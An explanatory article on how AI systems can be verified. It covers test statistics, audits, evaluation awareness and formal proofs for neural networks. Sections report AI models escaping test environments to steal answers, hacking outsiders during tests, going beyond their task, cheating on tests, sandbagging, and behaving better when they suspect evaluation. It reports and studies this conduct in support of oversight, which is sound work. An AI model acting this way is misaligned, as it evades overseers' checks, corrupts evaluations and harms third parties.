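# Verifying AI systems, and how governments can divide the research

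## What does it mean to verify an AI system, and why do governments want to?

AI verification means checking claims about an AI system with evidence that does not depend on trusting whoever makes the claim. For example, a company may claim that it tested a model for dangerous knowledge before releasing it, or a government may claim that a data centre on its territory does only civilian work. Verification covers the methods that someone else, possibly a rival, could use to find out whether such claims are true. These include tests, mathematical and cryptographic proofs, repeating a computation to see whether the result matches, measuring devices on chips and cables, and older methods such as inspections and interviews with staff. Most of the technical methods are new, and some exist only as designs.

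The field largely starts from *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, April 2020), a paper by researchers from thirty institutions, including OpenAI, Google and several universities. It was written for people who had watched AI companies publish ethics principles that no outsider could check. The paper proposed that developers instead make "verifiable claims", which are statements precise enough to be false and whose likelihood of being true can be judged from evidence and argument. It grouped the ways to support such claims into institutional ones (outside audits, or teams that attack a system with its owner's consent), software (records of how a system was developed) and hardware (secure chips, exact measurement of computing power).

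*Verification of Frontier AI*, a 2025 brief from the UN Scientific Advisory Board, keeps that sorting into human-led audits, software mechanisms and hardware mechanisms, and adds protection for whistleblowers. The brief is the nearest thing to an official statement of the field, but it gives the view of the board's independent scientists and doesn't commit the UN or any government.

### The parts of a check

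Researchers borrow the terms "prover" and "verifier" from computer security. The prover makes a claim and supplies evidence for it, and the verifier checks the claim. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper written mostly at the think tank RAND, the prover can be a company or a government, and the verifier can be a government body or a third party. A government may well play both roles, checking the companies on its own soil and then proving to other governments that those companies comply.

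A claim can be verified only if it is specific enough to be shown false. Brundage and colleagues list promises that developers commonly make. Some can be checked, such as following a stated protocol for handling data, but others, such as acting in line with society's interests, are too vague to check. The researchers suspect that this vagueness is the most serious obstacle to verification.

Settling a claim takes both evidence and an argument that connects the evidence to the claim. Safety engineers in aviation and nuclear power treat the claim, the evidence, and the argument separately, and the argument is often where an AI claim is weak. For example, a good test result from March is evidence about the model tested in March. Anyone who relies on that result in June must also argue that the model now in use is the same one.

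Several neighbouring words are easy to confuse with verification:

- An *evaluation* is a test of what a model can do or tends to do. It produces evidence, but a company that tests its own model and publishes the score is still asking for trust.
- An *audit* is an examination of a developer's systems and practices, usually by an outsider. It is one way of verifying, and depends on how much the auditor gets to see.
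- *Assurance* is the wider business of building justified confidence in a system. Regulators often require an "assurance case", a documented argument for some top-level claim, such as that a power station is safe.
- *Formal verification* is mathematical proof that a system meets a stated specification for every input in a stated range. Brundage and colleagues keep their own, looser sense apart from it, because for most claims about AI development evidence can only raise or lower the probability.

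### Two kinds of claim, and one example

A modern AI model consists mostly of a long list of numbers called weights. Training is the computation that sets the weights, and for the most advanced models it uses thousands of specialised chips for months. Inference is running the finished model to answer requests. Anyone who copies the weights gets the model without paying for the training, so developers guard the weights closely.

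Another device that comes up throughout the subject is the commitment, a short code that a computer calculates from a body of data, such as a file of weights. The same data always give the same code, any change to the data gives a different one, and nobody can in practice work out the data from the code. A developer can therefore hand over a commitment while keeping the weights secret. If it later swaps the weights and someone computes the code again, the new code won't match the original.

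Claims about AI fall into two kinds. Some are about what a model can or will do, such as that it cannot help a novice make a pathogen or that it will not deceive its users. Others are about what people do with models, including how they train them, which ones they run, and on which chips.

The difference matters because the two kinds of claim need different evidence. A claim about behaviour covers inputs that nobody has tried, and the UN Scientific Advisory Board says many properties of advanced models are hard to verify directly, even for their developers. Techniques for reading a model's inner workings are not yet good enough to convince another party. A claim about history or use concerns events, which can leave records. The board says several of these claims can be checked now or soon, including the amount of computing power and its split between training and inference, the location of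 chips, the origin of training data, and whether a developer followed its testing protocol.

Neither kind can replace the other. Baker and colleagues point out that a verifier could have a perfect set of tests but no confidential way to run them, or might not know about a hidden model that should be tested. Testing the public product from outside does not solve these problems, because a dishonest company might recognise the tester and send doctored answers, and the tester would never see a model that the company uses only internally. Even when the answers are genuine, a failed test does not show whether the safeguards were weak from the start or someone removed them by further training.

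The following example, used from here on, contains both kinds of claim: *the model running in this data centre is the one that passed the agreed tests*. Suppose one government makes this claim about a company on its territory and another wants to check it. Baker and colleagues divide the general problem into four goals, which apply to the example roughly as follows.

1. **The test results hold.** The agreed tests ran on an identified set of weights and gave the results that the prover reported.
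2. **The running model is that model.** The same weights are on the chips now, and the answers that users receive come from them. This has to stay true after the inspectors go home.
3. **The rest of the data centre is accounted for.** Otherwise an untested model could be running on the next rack.
4. **There is no hidden data centre.** Strictly, the sentence speaks only of "this" one. But a government that learned nothing about other sites would have learned rather little.

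A verifier could confirm every item on the list and the model could still be dangerous, because the tests themselves may be bad. Baker and colleagues treat choosing rules that actually reduce risk as a separate, unsolved problem. Their framework also covers only large-scale computing, meaning thousands of high-end chips running for months, so it could miss a few copies of the model on a small cluster.

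The parties would also have to agree in advance on whether "model" includes any filter around it. If the tested version sat behind a filter that blocked dangerous requests and the running version does not, the claim is misleading even though the weights match. *Trust, but P(verify)* (Panda, 2026) draws the same lesson from nuclear weapons, where definitions are annoying but critical.

### Two ways to be wrong

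A verifier can accept a false claim or reject a true one. With the same evidence, making one of these mistakes less often usually means making the other more often.

If a check wrongly raises an alarm one time in a hundred, running it weekly on twenty data centres produces about ten false alarms a year, even if nobody cheats. The verifier can make the check less sensitive, but it will then miss small violations. Baker and colleagues expect this difficulty with any method that relies on random samples and approximate measurements, because a small violation looks much like statistical noise.

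Between governments, accepting a false claim means that the side that kept the rules has held back its own industry while the other side pulled ahead. It may also face the very hazard it gave something up to avoid. A cheat, moreover, gets to choose where to cheat. Suppose a verifier would catch a swapped model 95 per cent of the time but a hidden data centre only 30 per cent of the time. The sensible cheat builds the hidden data centre, and the whole arrangement then has a 30 per cent chance of catching it, however good the other checks are. (Even this may be too kind, since a cheat could also spread small violations over several places and stay below the threshold in each.)

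Rejecting a true claim can end an agreement between states that everybody was keeping. A company wrongly accused by its regulator can usually go to court, but states have no equivalent authority above them. As Brundage and colleagues explain in an appendix on arms control, states mostly enforce agreements by reciprocity, so if one side breaks the rule, the others feel free to break it too.

An agreement with no verification can also collapse, because states that cannot see what a rival is doing may assume it is cheating and start cheating themselves. Panda advises against worst-case thinking in verification. One likely reason is that a verifier who treats every unexplained reading as a violation will rarely be fooled, but the false accusations will soon end the agreement.

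### Why checking and secrecy pull against each other

A verifier could reduce both errors by looking more closely, but with AI, the things worth inspecting (weights, training data and code) are what the prover most wants to hide. Companies fear losing their competitive advantage, and states fear that a rival will find weaknesses in their industrial or military systems.

A verifier can learn little by observing a computer from a distance. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *Effective AI Governance Requires Verification* (2025) notes that an inspector without special tools learns essentially nothing about what a computer is computing, even when standing in the same room. To learn more, the verifier has to get close to information that the inspected party wants to keep secret. The UN Scientific Advisory Board considers this "transparency-security tradeoff" most acute where even basic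 information, such as a site's location or computing capacity, could reveal other strategic secrets.

Scher and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* that physical access can often make up for technology that does not exist yet. That seems right, and it means that governments with enough political will need not wait for perfect devices. But the prover, the party being verified, has to give up some secrecy to allow that access.

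*AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) gives two reasons why the verifier also has secrets to keep. A test of whether a model understands biological weapons may itself contain knowledge about them. And a prover who sees the questions beforehand can train the model to pass them without removing the danger. In the running example, the tests' owner therefore wants to hide the tests from the company, which in turn wants to hide its model.

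The hope is that computer programs can carry out inspections instead of people, who would remember what they saw. Both sides can read a program in advance and check that it will output only the answer they agreed to share and keep nothing else. OpenMined, a nonprofit, has demonstrated a version of this with the AI company Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute, which tests advanced AI for the British government.

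Harack thinks current technology of this kind is good enough to start using on commercial models, but would not rely on it against a determined effort by the United States or China. Experts disagree widely about how soon hardware could handle verification between states. The UN board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to it being impossible.

### Why demand rose in 2026

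Governments that are considering restraints on AI have a reason to want verification. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a country may refuse to restrict its own companies unless it can see that its rivals are restricting theirs. Verification also has milder uses. Baker and colleagues suggest that if the United States could check how buyers use exported AI chips, it might not need to bar sales to whole countries. A country that buys AI services from abroad might want proof that the seller keeps none of its data.

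Verifying AI systems became more pressing in the summer of 2026. OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of an internal test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, to steal the answers to the test they were taking. Anthropic and Meta reported that their systems had also hacked outsiders during testing. Taylor (2026), who set up the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation and now runs an AI company, concluded in *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful* that the ability to check AI was falling behind AI itself.

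On 28 July employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). The signatories warned that companies were close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun anyone's ability to understand or control the results. Their one request was that the US government back an international effort on the technical and governance "tools needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI ...".

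*1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI* (Stan, 2026) gives the first-day count of signatories and reports that Anthropic and OpenAI had endorsed the letter as companies. By the next day the letter had more than 1,200 signatories, including Anthropic's chief executive and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta.

The signatories did not ask anyone to slow down yet, and their statement does not use the word "verification". Verification matters here because no company or country wants to slow down alone. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) cites experts who say the companies want government-backed rules for everyone at once, with some way to verify that a slowdown is really happening.

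In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators with employee-like access inside every leading company. He described this as the key step for making any promise about the pace of AI development verifiable (Amodei, 2026, *We Must Pace the Frontier*). Within nine hours, the heads of OpenAI, SpaceX and Google DeepMind backed the general direction (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Critics replied that a slowdown would only let China catch up. Amodei partly agreed, writing that democracies could slow down only by as much as their lead allowed.

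ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Amodei also ranked possible agreements with rival governments by difficulty. A ban on plainly dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons, would be easiest. An agreement to test models before release would be harder, and a speed limit on AI that improves itself would be harder still. The running example falls under the agreement on testing. A speed limit would be harder to verify because the verifier would have to know what research a company is doing long before there is a finished model to test.

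By November Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators, and the United States and China had taken steps towards a hotline for reporting AI incidents, according to Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Embedded evaluators may satisfy an American regulator, but it is hard to imagine Beijing accepting their word, or Washington accepting the word of Chinese evaluators. The technical tools for verification between the two governments are not ready. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, surveys the work in *Recent work on AI workload verification* and thinks a treaty to pause training today would probably mean switching data centres off and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would allow the data centres to be switched back on.

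## How much can testing show about a model?

In the running example, a government wants to know whether the model in a data centre is the one that passed the agreed tests. Even if everyone agrees that it is, the government still has to work out what the pass shows about the model, which is usually less than the word "passed" suggests.

### From a property to a score

The nearest thing to an official procedure is NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). NAAIMES is a network of government AI institutes with ten members, including the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union and Japan, but not China. The steps below roughly follow the paper's guidance, using as an example the claim that a model cannot break into a company's computer network without human help.

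The evaluator first defines the property being tested, and that definition limits what anyone can conclude from the results. "Break into a network" is too loose a definition, because some networks are much better defended than others, and a model that fails in an hour without hacking tools may succeed in a day with them.

The tasks in a test, say forty simulated networks, have to represent all the networks that matter. If the tasks are too easy or too hard, every model gets much the same score. If a model was trained on the tasks, it may have memorized the answers. Evaluators can reduce that risk by keeping the tasks private, though secrecy creates other problems.

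The evaluator then tries to draw out the model's full ability, which researchers call elicitation. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) lists the usual methods in *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, including better prompts, access to tools such as a command line, and generating several answers and picking the best. AISI cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training computation would have. An evaluator who does this poorly can therefore mistake a strong model for a weak one. Evaluators can also overestimate a model if they refine the prompts on the same tasks they use for the final score. NAAIMES suggests tuning on 70 to 80 per cent of the tasks and taking the score only from the rest.

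Scoring is simple when a program can check the result, for example whether the model retrieved a certain file. For open-ended answers, evaluators often use another language model as the marker, and they need to compare its marks with human ones on a sample. The score also depends on how attempts are counted. A model with a one-in-ten chance of success on each attempt at every task scores 10 per cent on average. If a task counts as solved when any of ten attempts succeeds, the same model scores about 65 per cent. The second number is arguably the relevant one for a dangerous ability, since an attacker can try again.

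A score can also overstate a model's ability if the model cheats. According to The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*, every model AISI examined attempted to cheat on cybersecurity tests. Someone therefore has to read the transcripts as well as the scores.

The last step is to infer from the sample of tasks how the model will behave in real use, and the official guidance does not cover it. NAAIMES explicitly leaves the interpretation of results out of its scope, along with tests of what a model tends to do rather than what it can do. Its ten members have agreed on a good deal about how to run a test, but not yet on how to interpret the result.

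In tests of ability, a success is much more informative than a failure. A model that breaks into a simulated network can do it, while a model that fails may only have needed a better prompt. How close better prompts and other elicitation methods can bring test results to a model's full ability is "a messy empirical question", according to *When does capability elicitation bound risk*, an Alignment Forum post.

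In June 2026, METR, a nonprofit that tests advanced models, gave Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 a set of 38 of its hardest software tasks (METR, 2026). The model solved some that every public model METR had previously tried had failed, and METR could not use the tasks to put an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably could not reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks, but that judgment relied partly on information from Anthropic. Using such information is reasonable, but it requires some of the trust in the developer that verification is supposed to make unnecessary.

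### What a clean run rules out

Other claims are about what a model will do, for instance that it won't deceive its users. AISI considers testing these claims a significantly harder scientific problem than measuring ability, because the evaluator has to find out whether the model misbehaves when it has the opportunity. The basic method is to create many such opportunities and count how often the model misbehaves.

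Suppose there are none. Let *f* be the probability that the model fails in a single trial. It passes one trial with probability 1 − *f*, and if the trials are independent, it passes all *n* of them with probability

(1 − *f*)^*n*

The evaluator does not know *f*, but can ask how large it could be before a clean run became implausible. The usual cut-off for "implausible" is 5 per cent. Setting (1 − *f*)^*n* equal to 0.05 and taking natural logarithms gives *n* × ln(1 − *f*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *f* is small, ln(1 − *f*) is very close to −*f*, so

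*f* ≈ 3/*n*

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the 95 per cent upper bound on a model's failure rate is about 0.1 per cent. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 trials would be less than 5 per cent. Statisticians call this the rule of three, because the bound is about three divided by the number of trials.

At a failure rate of 0.1 per cent, a service that handles ten million requests a day would fail 10,000 times a day. A persistent attacker who makes 1,000 independent attempts, each with a 0.1 per cent chance of success, has about a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. To lower the bound to one in a million, the evaluator would need three million trials without a failure. That may be feasible for short questions with automatic marking, but hardly for tasks that take hours.

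The 95 per cent describes how often the method works, not the probability that this particular model is below the bound. If a government tests twenty models that all fail exactly 0.1 per cent of the time, about one of them will get through 3,000 trials without a failure. A developer who may keep submitting versions until one passes can therefore pass by chance without cheating on any single test, so an agreement should count every attempt.

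The parties could, however, allow one or two failures, provided they set the number beforehand. With one failure in 3,000 trials, the upper bound rises only to about 0.16 per cent.

### Where the bound fails

The derivation assumes that the trials are independent. If an evaluator asks 300 questions ten times each, and the model nearly always gives the same kind of answer to the same question, the effective sample size is closer to 300 than to 3,000 and the bound is closer to 1 per cent. In February 2026 the US standards agency NIST published statistical methods that often measure the uncertainty in test scores more precisely, and demonstrated them on 22 models and three common benchmarks. But better statistical methods can't make up for questions that nobody thought to ask.

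A more serious assumption is that the trials resemble real use. A model's failure rate differs between kinds of situations, and the bound applies only to the mix that the evaluator sampled.

Two investigations by Anthropic show how much the situation matters. The first dealt with the company's models hacking outsiders during tests. In Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company describes searching about 481 million transcripts by machine and finding four incidents. All four came from one partner's cybersecurity tests, in which a configuration mistake had connected the models to the open internet. If each incident fills one transcript, a random sample of 3,000 would have had about a one in 40,000 chance of including any of them. (Four in 481 million is not a failure rate, since many of the transcripts gave the model no comparable opportunity.)

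The second investigation examined a test in which AISI had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond its task in nine of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. An evaluator who happened to choose this setting would have found the problem within a few dozen runs, but would almost certainly have missed it by sampling ordinary transcripts. For rare but serious failures, choosing the right setting probably matters more than running another thousand trials.

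### Tests that the model recognises

The bound also fails if the model behaves differently when it thinks somebody is testing it. This worry was once mostly theoretical, but in December 2026 AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that, in 96 per cent of cases, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose the model always behaves well when it suspects a test, so that only the other runs are evidence about ordinary use. Then only 120 of the 3,000 clean trials would count, and the upper bound would rise from 0.1 per cent to 2.5 per cent. This assumption is too pessimistic in one respect, because a model can suspect a test and still behave exactly as it would have otherwise. But 120 may be too many trials to count. NAAIMES warns that a model may have recognised a test even if it never mentions one, and that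 measuring unspoken awareness is still an open research problem.

Evaluators therefore need to know how much a model's behaviour changes when it suspects it is being tested, but there is little evidence on this. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an informal experiment on a task where Anthropic's models often cheat. When a line at the start said that the task was part of a benchmark, Fable 5.2 cheated in 7 per cent of runs, compared with 34 per cent without the line. The rate for its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed (53 per cent compared with 57 per cent). The work took a couple of days and covered a single task, and peralice calls it very tentative. But evaluators could easily copy the design by running the same test with and without the clue and reporting the difference.

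Anthropic's investigators looked for the effect of test awareness using tools that read the model's internal state, and a judge then scored whether that awareness had shaped a concrete choice. According to cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, the judge found that it had in 43 per cent of the audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three earlier models. cheema objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether the choices became better or worse, or by how much, which readers need in order to correct the test results.

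Even specialists with good access can disagree about what caused an improvement. After the AISI incident, both AISI and Anthropic found that newer models behaved better than Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), they disagreed about whether the improvement came from better training or from the models' awareness of the test. A government could not have determined which explanation was right from the scores alone.

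An obvious remedy is to make tests more realistic, but that can be dangerous. AISI had provided internet access because a real attacker would have it. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (AISI, 2026) describes how the institute paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident, tightened internet access and added live monitoring. These precautions are sensible, though some of them presumably make the tests less realistic.

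### Audits that look inside

An evaluator with black-box access to a model can only exchange messages with it. White-box access also lets the evaluator see the model's activations, the numbers it computes between reading a text and answering it. For example, the evaluator can train a simple detector, called a probe, to recognize the pattern of activations that tends to accompany deception. Another tool, the sparse autoencoder, splits the activations into features that people can label, such as "criticism of governments".

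An auditor may also ask for the training data and records. Apollo Research tests models for deception, and its paper *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026) lists four claims that a developer should be able to support about whether a model will try to subvert its developer's control. One is that training never rewarded such behaviour. Questioning the finished model cannot settle this, so Apollo wants outside evaluators to have deep and lasting access within the company.

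Researchers test whether audits work by planting a flaw in a model and asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it. The largest such test, *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026), used 56 versions of an openly available model, each with one of fourteen hidden behaviours and trained not to confess it. One behaviour was a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests in policy discussions, the kind of bias a foreign government would want to detect. An AI agent investigated every model sixteen times with each set of tools and made ten guesses at the end of each investigation. The researchers counted an investigation as a success if any guess was right.

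With ordinary conversation alone, the auditor succeeded 35.5 per cent of the time. The best tool, in which a second AI wrote many varied texts for the model to continue, raised this to 58.0 per cent. Tools that read or altered the model's internals raised the success rate from 40.2 to 46.9 per cent on the easiest group of models, but slightly lowered it on the models trained more strongly against confessing. There were exceptions, such as a hidden bias against AI regulation, for which a sparse autoencoder raised the auditor's success rate from one in sixteen to eight in sixteen.

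White-box access therefore doesn't guarantee a better audit, at least with these tools and this auditor, a fairly small model by late-2026 standards. Human teams have sometimes done better. Sheshadri and colleagues mention an earlier contest in which three of four teams found a planted objective.

*AuditBench* can't show how often an auditor would accuse a sound model, because every model in it had a planted flaw. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) included sound models. Sandbagging means hiding an ability during a test. One team, mostly from AISI, prepared five models, two of which sandbagged. A second team had 160 person-hours to identify the sandbaggers by reading transcripts, questioning the models and using probes. It missed one sandbagger and accused all three sound models, so it judged only one of the five correctly, which is worse than random guessing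 would do on average. After another 80 person-hours, in which the auditors could also train the models, they got two right.

More encouragingly, training a sandbagging model on a single correct answer to a test question restored its full performance. The same training sometimes also improved models that weren't sandbagging, so it was a poor way to tell which ones were. But a government worried about a dangerous ability may not need to know whether a model is sandbagging. It can treat the higher score as the model's real level, as long as the developer lets the government train a copy of the model.

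Taylor and colleagues offer no statistical guarantees, since they had only one team of auditors and ten models, including the practice round. It's unclear how closely planted flaws resemble natural ones. Taylor and colleagues think their models may be harder to catch than models that came to sandbag by accident, while Sheshadri and colleagues suspect theirs may be easier to catch than models whose faults emerge more diffusely.

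A third experiment suggests which flaws auditors are likely to miss. In *How to train your model organism* (2026), researchers planted biases about race, gender and age in models for clinical use. When auditors had no access to a model's internals, their success correlated strongly (0.79) with how often the bias came up in the model's written reasoning. An audit of this kind is therefore weakest at ruling out flaws that rarely come up there, which are the ones a verifier would fear most.

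### What a pass entitles a government to say

METR's (2026) summary on Mythos 5.2 is a useful example of how to word findings. METR writes that it is uncertain but thinks it unlikely that the model can fully automate AI research. It gives the date of its observations, identifies the early snapshot it tested, and describes its access. It also discloses that Anthropic could review and edit the text. Such editing rights would probably be unacceptable between governments.

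Following that example, a government whose evaluators had seen 3,000 clean trials could say something like this:

> In March our evaluators ran 3,000 independent trials of the agreed kind on the model covered by this commitment, with its usual filters on, and saw no failures. If real use resembles the trials, and the model does not behave better when it suspects a test, we can be 95 per cent confident that it fails less than once in a thousand uses.

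A government whose tests find no failure cannot say that the model is safe, or that it is incapable of something the evaluators failed to make it do. A confirmed failure supports a firmer statement, because it shows that the behaviour is possible whatever the quality of the other trials. A second government that did not take part in the tests would also need enough detail to judge the statement for itself.

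The statement should also carry an expiry date. In September 2026, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for a new model put the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned behaviour at "low" instead of "very low", citing greater uncertainty after the incidents in cyber tests. An agreement that treated a pass as permanent could not take such news into account. The parties would do better to agree in advance on what reopens the question, such as further training, a change of filters or a serious incident with a related model.

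## Can a property of a neural network be proved?

Testing doesn't show what a model does on inputs that nobody tried, so 3,000 clean trials could only put a bound on its failure rate. Formal verification proves that a model's output meets an exact condition, called the specification, for every input in a stated range. Researchers can produce such proofs for small neural networks and simple conditions, but not for anything like a modern language model.

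In a typical problem, the network classifies images. A computer stores a colour picture of 32 by 32 pixels as a list of 3,072 numbers. The range might contain every picture in which each number differs from the original by at most one step of brightness, and the specification might require the network to give the same answer for all of them. Even if each value could change only by a whole step, the number of possible pictures would have more than 1,400 digits. A single proof can cover all these pictures, which are too many to test individually.

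### A network small enough to check by hand

A neural network passes numbers through layers of simple units. A common kind of unit adds up its inputs, each multiplied by a weight, and then applies a function called ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into zero. Suppose a network has one input, *x*, which lies between 0 and 1, and two hidden units that both compute ReLU(*x*). The output is their difference:

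*y* = ReLU(*x*) − ReLU(*x*)

The output is obviously always 0. Suppose, though, that a program has to prove something weaker, that *y* stays between −0.6 and 0.6.

The simplest method, interval arithmetic, finds the lowest and highest value of each unit and combines them. Each hidden unit lies between 0 and 1, so the method puts their difference, *y*, between 0 − 1 = −1 and 1 − 0 = 1. This range is correct but too wide to prove the statement. For *y* to reach −1, the first unit would have to be 0 while the second was 1, which can't happen because both depend on the same *x*. Interval arithmetic doesn't rule this out because it tracks the range of each unit but not how the units vary together. In a real network, thousands of units share the same inputs, and the bounds tend to get looser from layer to layer.

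A program can do better by writing each unit as a formula in *x*. For *x* between 0 and 1, ReLU(*x*) is simply *x*, so *y* = *x* − *x* = 0 and the proof is complete. The harder case is when *x* can be negative. If *x* runs from −1 to 1, the graph of ReLU has a bend at 0 and no single straight line matches it, but two lines can enclose it:

α*x* ≤ ReLU(*x*) ≤ (*x* + 1)/2

The lower line works for any slope α between 0 and 1. The output can't exceed the upper line minus the lower one, so

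*y* ≤ (*x* + 1)/2 − α*x* = ½ + (½ − α)*x*

With α = 0 the right-hand side reaches 1, which is no better than interval arithmetic. With α = ½ the *x* disappears and *y* is at most ½. The same argument gives a lower bound of −½, which is enough to prove the statement. Modern programs search for good slopes like this one throughout a network, which takes more computation than interval arithmetic but gives much tighter bounds.

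If the statement were that *y* stays between −0.1 and 0.1, even the best slope would fail, and the program would have to split the problem into two cases, *x* negative and *x* positive. Both units are 0 in the first case and equal *x* in the second, so *y* is 0 in both. This technique, called branch and bound, can in principle settle any problem of this kind about a ReLU network. But each split doubles the number of cases, and a network with 300 units that could each fall on either side of the bend has up to 2^300 combinations, or about 10^90. Good programs split only where it helps and drop a case as soon as the bounds settle it, but they still sometimes run out of time.

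### What the best programs can prove

Researchers have compared their verification programs in an annual competition since 2020. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that the winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 per cent. It proved the property in 1,982 of these and found a counterexample, an input that breaks the specification, in the other 1,182.

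The main track had 24 sets of problems, compared with 16 in the previous year's contest, which Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) describe in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. The teams vote on which sets to include, so the 94 per cent is a success rate on problems that the field considers worth attempting now. It isn't the share of useful properties that anyone could prove. Four of the sets give an idea of the range:

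| Problem set | What the network does | Parameters | What the program tries to prove |
|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | Advises aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision | 13,000 | The advice obeys a given rule over a range of flight situations |
| safeNLP | Sorts sentences into two classes | 4,000 | Rewordings of a sentence stay in the same class |
| ViT | Classifies small pictures | 68,000–76,000 | The answer survives a change of one brightness step in every number |
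| VGGNet16 | Classifies large pictures | 138 million | The answer survives changes to anything from one pixel to the whole picture |

Parameters are mostly weights, and a language model with a trillion of them, a realistic size in late 2026, is about 7,000 times larger than the largest network in the competition. That ratio understates how far verification is from handling language models, because some of the problems for the largest network let only a single pixel change. Language models are transformers, a design with more complicated functions than ReLU. The networks in the ViT set are also transformers, but the proposers cut them down to two or three layers to make them manageable. They classify only about 60 per cent of ordinary pictures correctly, and a trillion-parameter model is some 13 million times larger than they are.

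The specifications are also far from the claims that governments care about. The closest is probably in safeNLP, where one of the networks recognises when a user is asking whether a chatbot is a machine. safeNLP starts with such a question, adds generated misspellings and paraphrases, and uses a language model to turn each version into a list of 30 numbers. It then draws the smallest box that contains all the versions. The program has to prove that the small network classifies every point in the box as the same kind of question. The proof doesn't cover the language model that produced the numbers, so a paraphrase nobody generated could land outside the box.

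Developers can train a network to be easier to verify, but this can make it less accurate. In one case that Ladner and colleagues describe, a classifier trained with the latest of these methods to sort pictures into ten categories got only 58 per cent of ordinary pictures right. α,β-CROWN could prove that the answer was correct and stable for 35 per cent of the pictures when each number could move by up to eight steps.

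When one of these programs reports "proved", it also doesn't necessarily supply a proof that someone else can check. Eight of the 13 programs gave at least one wrong answer or reported a counterexample without producing it. The winner did so once, and the program in fourth place 94 times. Anyone can confirm a counterexample by running the network on it, but the competition doesn't yet require comparable evidence when a program reports "proved". Ladner and colleagues name that as a longer-term goal. Until then, a second government would need the network's weights so that it could run its own verification programs. A smaller problem is that many of the programs assume exact arithmetic, while real chips round their results, so a proof may not hold for inputs extremely close to the boundary between two answers.

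### Proving what the AI does instead

One way around the size of modern networks is to prove things about the actions they propose. In 2024 David Dalrymple and other researchers, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, put forward a family of such approaches under the name "guaranteed safe AI". It has three parts, which would look roughly like this for an AI that runs a power grid:

- The *world model* is a mathematical description of how the AI affects the outside world. For the grid, it would contain equations for how power stations, lines and demand respond to each instruction.
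- The *safety specification* defines which effects are acceptable. It could, for instance, cap the probability of a blackout at one in 10,000 per year.
- The *verifier*, here a program and not a party to an agreement, supplies a proof that the AI meets the specification as long as the world behaves as the model describes. Outsiders can audit the proof.

The grid's operator could then install a gatekeeper between the AI and the grid, without having to prove anything about the AI's trillion parameters. The AI's plan goes ahead only if it comes with a valid proof. Otherwise a simpler backup controller takes over.

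This works only if proofs are much easier to check than to find. Suppose a controller halves the grid's deviation from its target frequency, *d*, every second. Then *d*² falls to a quarter of its value each second, so the deviation can't grow. Mathematicians call a quantity like this a Lyapunov function. For a complicated grid, an AI might have to search for a long time to find one, but confirming that it always falls is easier. Confirming this can still be hard when the system includes a neural network. A VNN-COMP problem set of this type, about keeping a simulated drone stable, uses a network with only 275 parameters.

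The main objection to guaranteed safe AI is that the specification can be hard to write. Engineers can define a blackout, but nobody has a mathematical definition of helping a novice make a pathogen. Whether a page of biology helps someone make a weapon depends on what they already know and what equipment they have, and the same page may help someone else develop a vaccine. A world model for a general chatbot would also have to describe people and institutions well enough to support a proof. If the model left out one route to harm, even a valid proof would not rule out harm by that route.

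Nora Ammann, one of Dalrymple's co-authors, now directs a British research programme that grew out of the proposal. The programme's current plan, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (2026), contains most of the proponents' reply. Where knowledge is poor, the world model can include a range of probabilities instead of a single one, and the proof must hold across that range. While the system runs, a monitor can compare events with the model and raise an alarm when they diverge. AI tools can help people look for cases that a specification has missed. Operators can also confine an AI to tasks that engineers already know how to model, such as balancing a power grid, so that it doesn't have to act in the open world.

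The reply is convincing for the grid but much less so for a chatbot. A monitor may raise the alarm only after the harm is done. Confining some AIs to well-understood tasks also gives limited protection if others release unconfined ones, so the proposal needs wide agreement on gatekeepers as well as good mathematics.

### How the British programme changed course

The programme belongs to the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which funds high-risk research for the British government. Dalrymple launched it in 2024 to show that AI can do valuable work under mathematical guarantees, and so help build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers.

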